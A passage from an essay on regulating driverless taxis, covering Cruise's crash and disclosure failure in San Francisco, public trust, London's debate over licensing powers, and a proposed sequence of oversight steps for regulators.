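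The crash still mattered in its own right. The DMV said in its order that the pullover increased the risk of further injury, which is a safety failure even if a company reports it openly. Pony.ai lost a permit in 2021 after a test car hit a road divider and a sign, although nobody was hurt and the company hid nothing. Cruise was also on poor terms with the city before October. If Cruise had been candid, it might have had to fix its software and run a smaller fleet for some months, but it probably would not have lost everything.

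The damage also went beyond one incident, because officials and residents depend on companies for most of their safety data. Recall the resident who thinks there is one chance in five that a company's figures are badly wrong, and for whom the cars therefore seem exactly as dangerous as human drivers. If the company hides something and that chance rises to one in two, the expected harm becomes

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.75

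times a human driver's, although the cars haven't changed at all. Hiding a fact about one crash can therefore cost a company more trust than the crash itself.

It is harder to say whether the public reacted in this way, because nobody seems to have surveyed the same residents before the crash, after it and after the suspension. The experiments on blame suggest that people respond strongly to whether somebody was hurt, and many San Franciscans may have remembered only that a robotaxi dragged a woman along the street. A vignette experiment could separate the effect of the harm from the effect of the company's disclosure. Some readers would learn that the car stopped after the impact and others that it dragged the victim. The company would disclose everything in half the versions and leave out the worst detail in the rest.

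### Who has to agree

Cruise had permission from two state agencies, and San Francisco had no vote in their decisions. In January 2023, its county transportation authority had already asked the Public Utilities Commission to refuse Waymo permission to operate commercially throughout the city, citing emergency calls about stalled and erratic cars.

The social scientist Jack Stilgoe has asked whom a company needs to convince that its self-driving cars are safe. In *How Can We Know a Self-Driving Car Is Safe?* (2021), based on public workshops and 50 interviews with people who develop or study the cars, Stilgoe found two ways of talking about safety. Some developers treat it as a number and publish miles and crash rates to reassure people. Others treat it as something engineers have to build in and demonstrate, which means explaining why the system behaves as it does. Members of the public also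 wanted to know what the cars were for. Stilgoe concludes that the question "how safe is safe enough?" is incomplete unless it also specifies for what purpose and for whom.

This helps explain why a good crash record may not end an argument. A resident might accept some danger from a service that takes disabled people to hospital, but much less from one that mainly draws passengers away from buses and adds traffic. An official who hears only a complaint about safety will answer with a crash statistic, which doesn't address the resident's objection to the service's purpose. But Stilgoe's questions don't settle what the official should do when residents disagree about that purpose, and a company could reasonably object that nobody has to justify the purpose of an ordinary taxi.

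In August 2022, the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation published a report on responsible innovation in self-driving vehicles. It proposed, among other things, that the vehicles be clearly labelled so that people know what they are sharing the road with. Labelling shows modest respect for people who never agreed to the risk, because a pedestrian who knows that no one is driving won't wait for eye contact before crossing. Companies may dislike labels, since the visible marking that Sullivan and colleagues tested made some people trust the cars less. Koopman and Widen note that the British report identifies important policy issues but gives no method for deciding whether a particular vehicle is safe enough.

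London is now debating who should regulate driverless vehicles. The national government allows companies to test them there, and Transport for London, the city's transport authority, has no say in this. The government will also issue permits for driverless passenger services, but only with Transport for London's consent for each one. In October 2026, the London Assembly Transport Committee argued that this isn't enough, and that the government should give the city, which already licenses taxis and minicabs, the power to license and regulate these services.

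The committee's case rests mostly on matters that a national safety test would not cover. The cars on trial are not wheelchair accessible and would have no driver to help passengers. They could hold up buses or block a busy junction. Minicab drivers fear for their livelihoods. Members also heard from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when driverless cars arrived there and who questioned the companies' safety claims. City officials know the local streets and have to deal with the congestion.

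There are also good arguments for national control. A software fault endangers people wherever the fleet runs, so one expert regulator makes more sense than dozens of small ones. A city could also use its veto to protect existing taxi firms, and the people whom safer cars would have saved would never know it. A sensible division would let the national regulator decide whether a vehicle can drive safely and the city decide where, when and on what terms it may operate.

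London's present power falls short of that because the city can use it only once, before the service starts there. Transport for London has promised guidance on how it will decide but hasn't given a date. If consent expired after two years, the city could judge the service on its record. Even then, a transport authority's agreement is only a substitute for the agreement of the people who walk past the cars, and it is a better substitute if officials have asked them. In a 2026 poll cited by the California State Assembly, 81% of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, but 61% said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. The poll comes from a safety campaign group and records how people expect to feel, but it suggests that much of the opposition is to cars that nobody has checked.

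### A sequence for a regulator

**Before approval**, the regulator should:

1. Publish the standard, including the group of human drivers and the roads that it will use for comparison.
2. Identify one company that will answer for the vehicle, and confirm that it can pay for the harm it causes.
3. Have independent engineers review the safety case.
4. List the groups whose risk must not rise, and require the company to report injuries for each of them.
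5. Ask the city and its residents about routes, hours and emergency access, early enough for the answers to change the permit.

Most of this can happen while the company finishes testing. A company that offers a favourable average but wants to keep all the evidence behind it confidential is a warning sign. Some trade secrets are legitimate, but the evidence that a car can brake for a pedestrian should rarely be one.

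**During operation**, the company should start with a small fleet and expand only when its safety record supports it. It should report mileage, injuries, traffic violations, hard braking and blocked lanes, and tell the regulator about important software updates before they reach the whole fleet. Police and emergency crews should send their own reports directly to the regulator, who can compare them with the company's. If cyclists' injuries rise or cars keep stopping in front of ambulances, the regulator can limit the service's area or hours while the company fixes the problem, rather than wait for a disaster to justify a suspension. The system is failing if officials learn about a pattern from social media, as the DMV did with stalled cars.

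After a serious crash, the company should preserve the data and, within a day, give the regulator the full footage and a written account of everything the car did, including after the impact. A named executive should sign the account and correct it as soon as the company learns more. If the fault could recur, the regulator should immediately restrict the fleet in the conditions where the crash happened. In the invented crash, which happened on a wet night, that might mean keeping the taxis off the road in heavy rain. Independent investigators should then establish the cause and publish it, and someone other than the company should test the repair before the restriction ends. It is a warning sign if the regulator learns an important fact from anyone other than the company.
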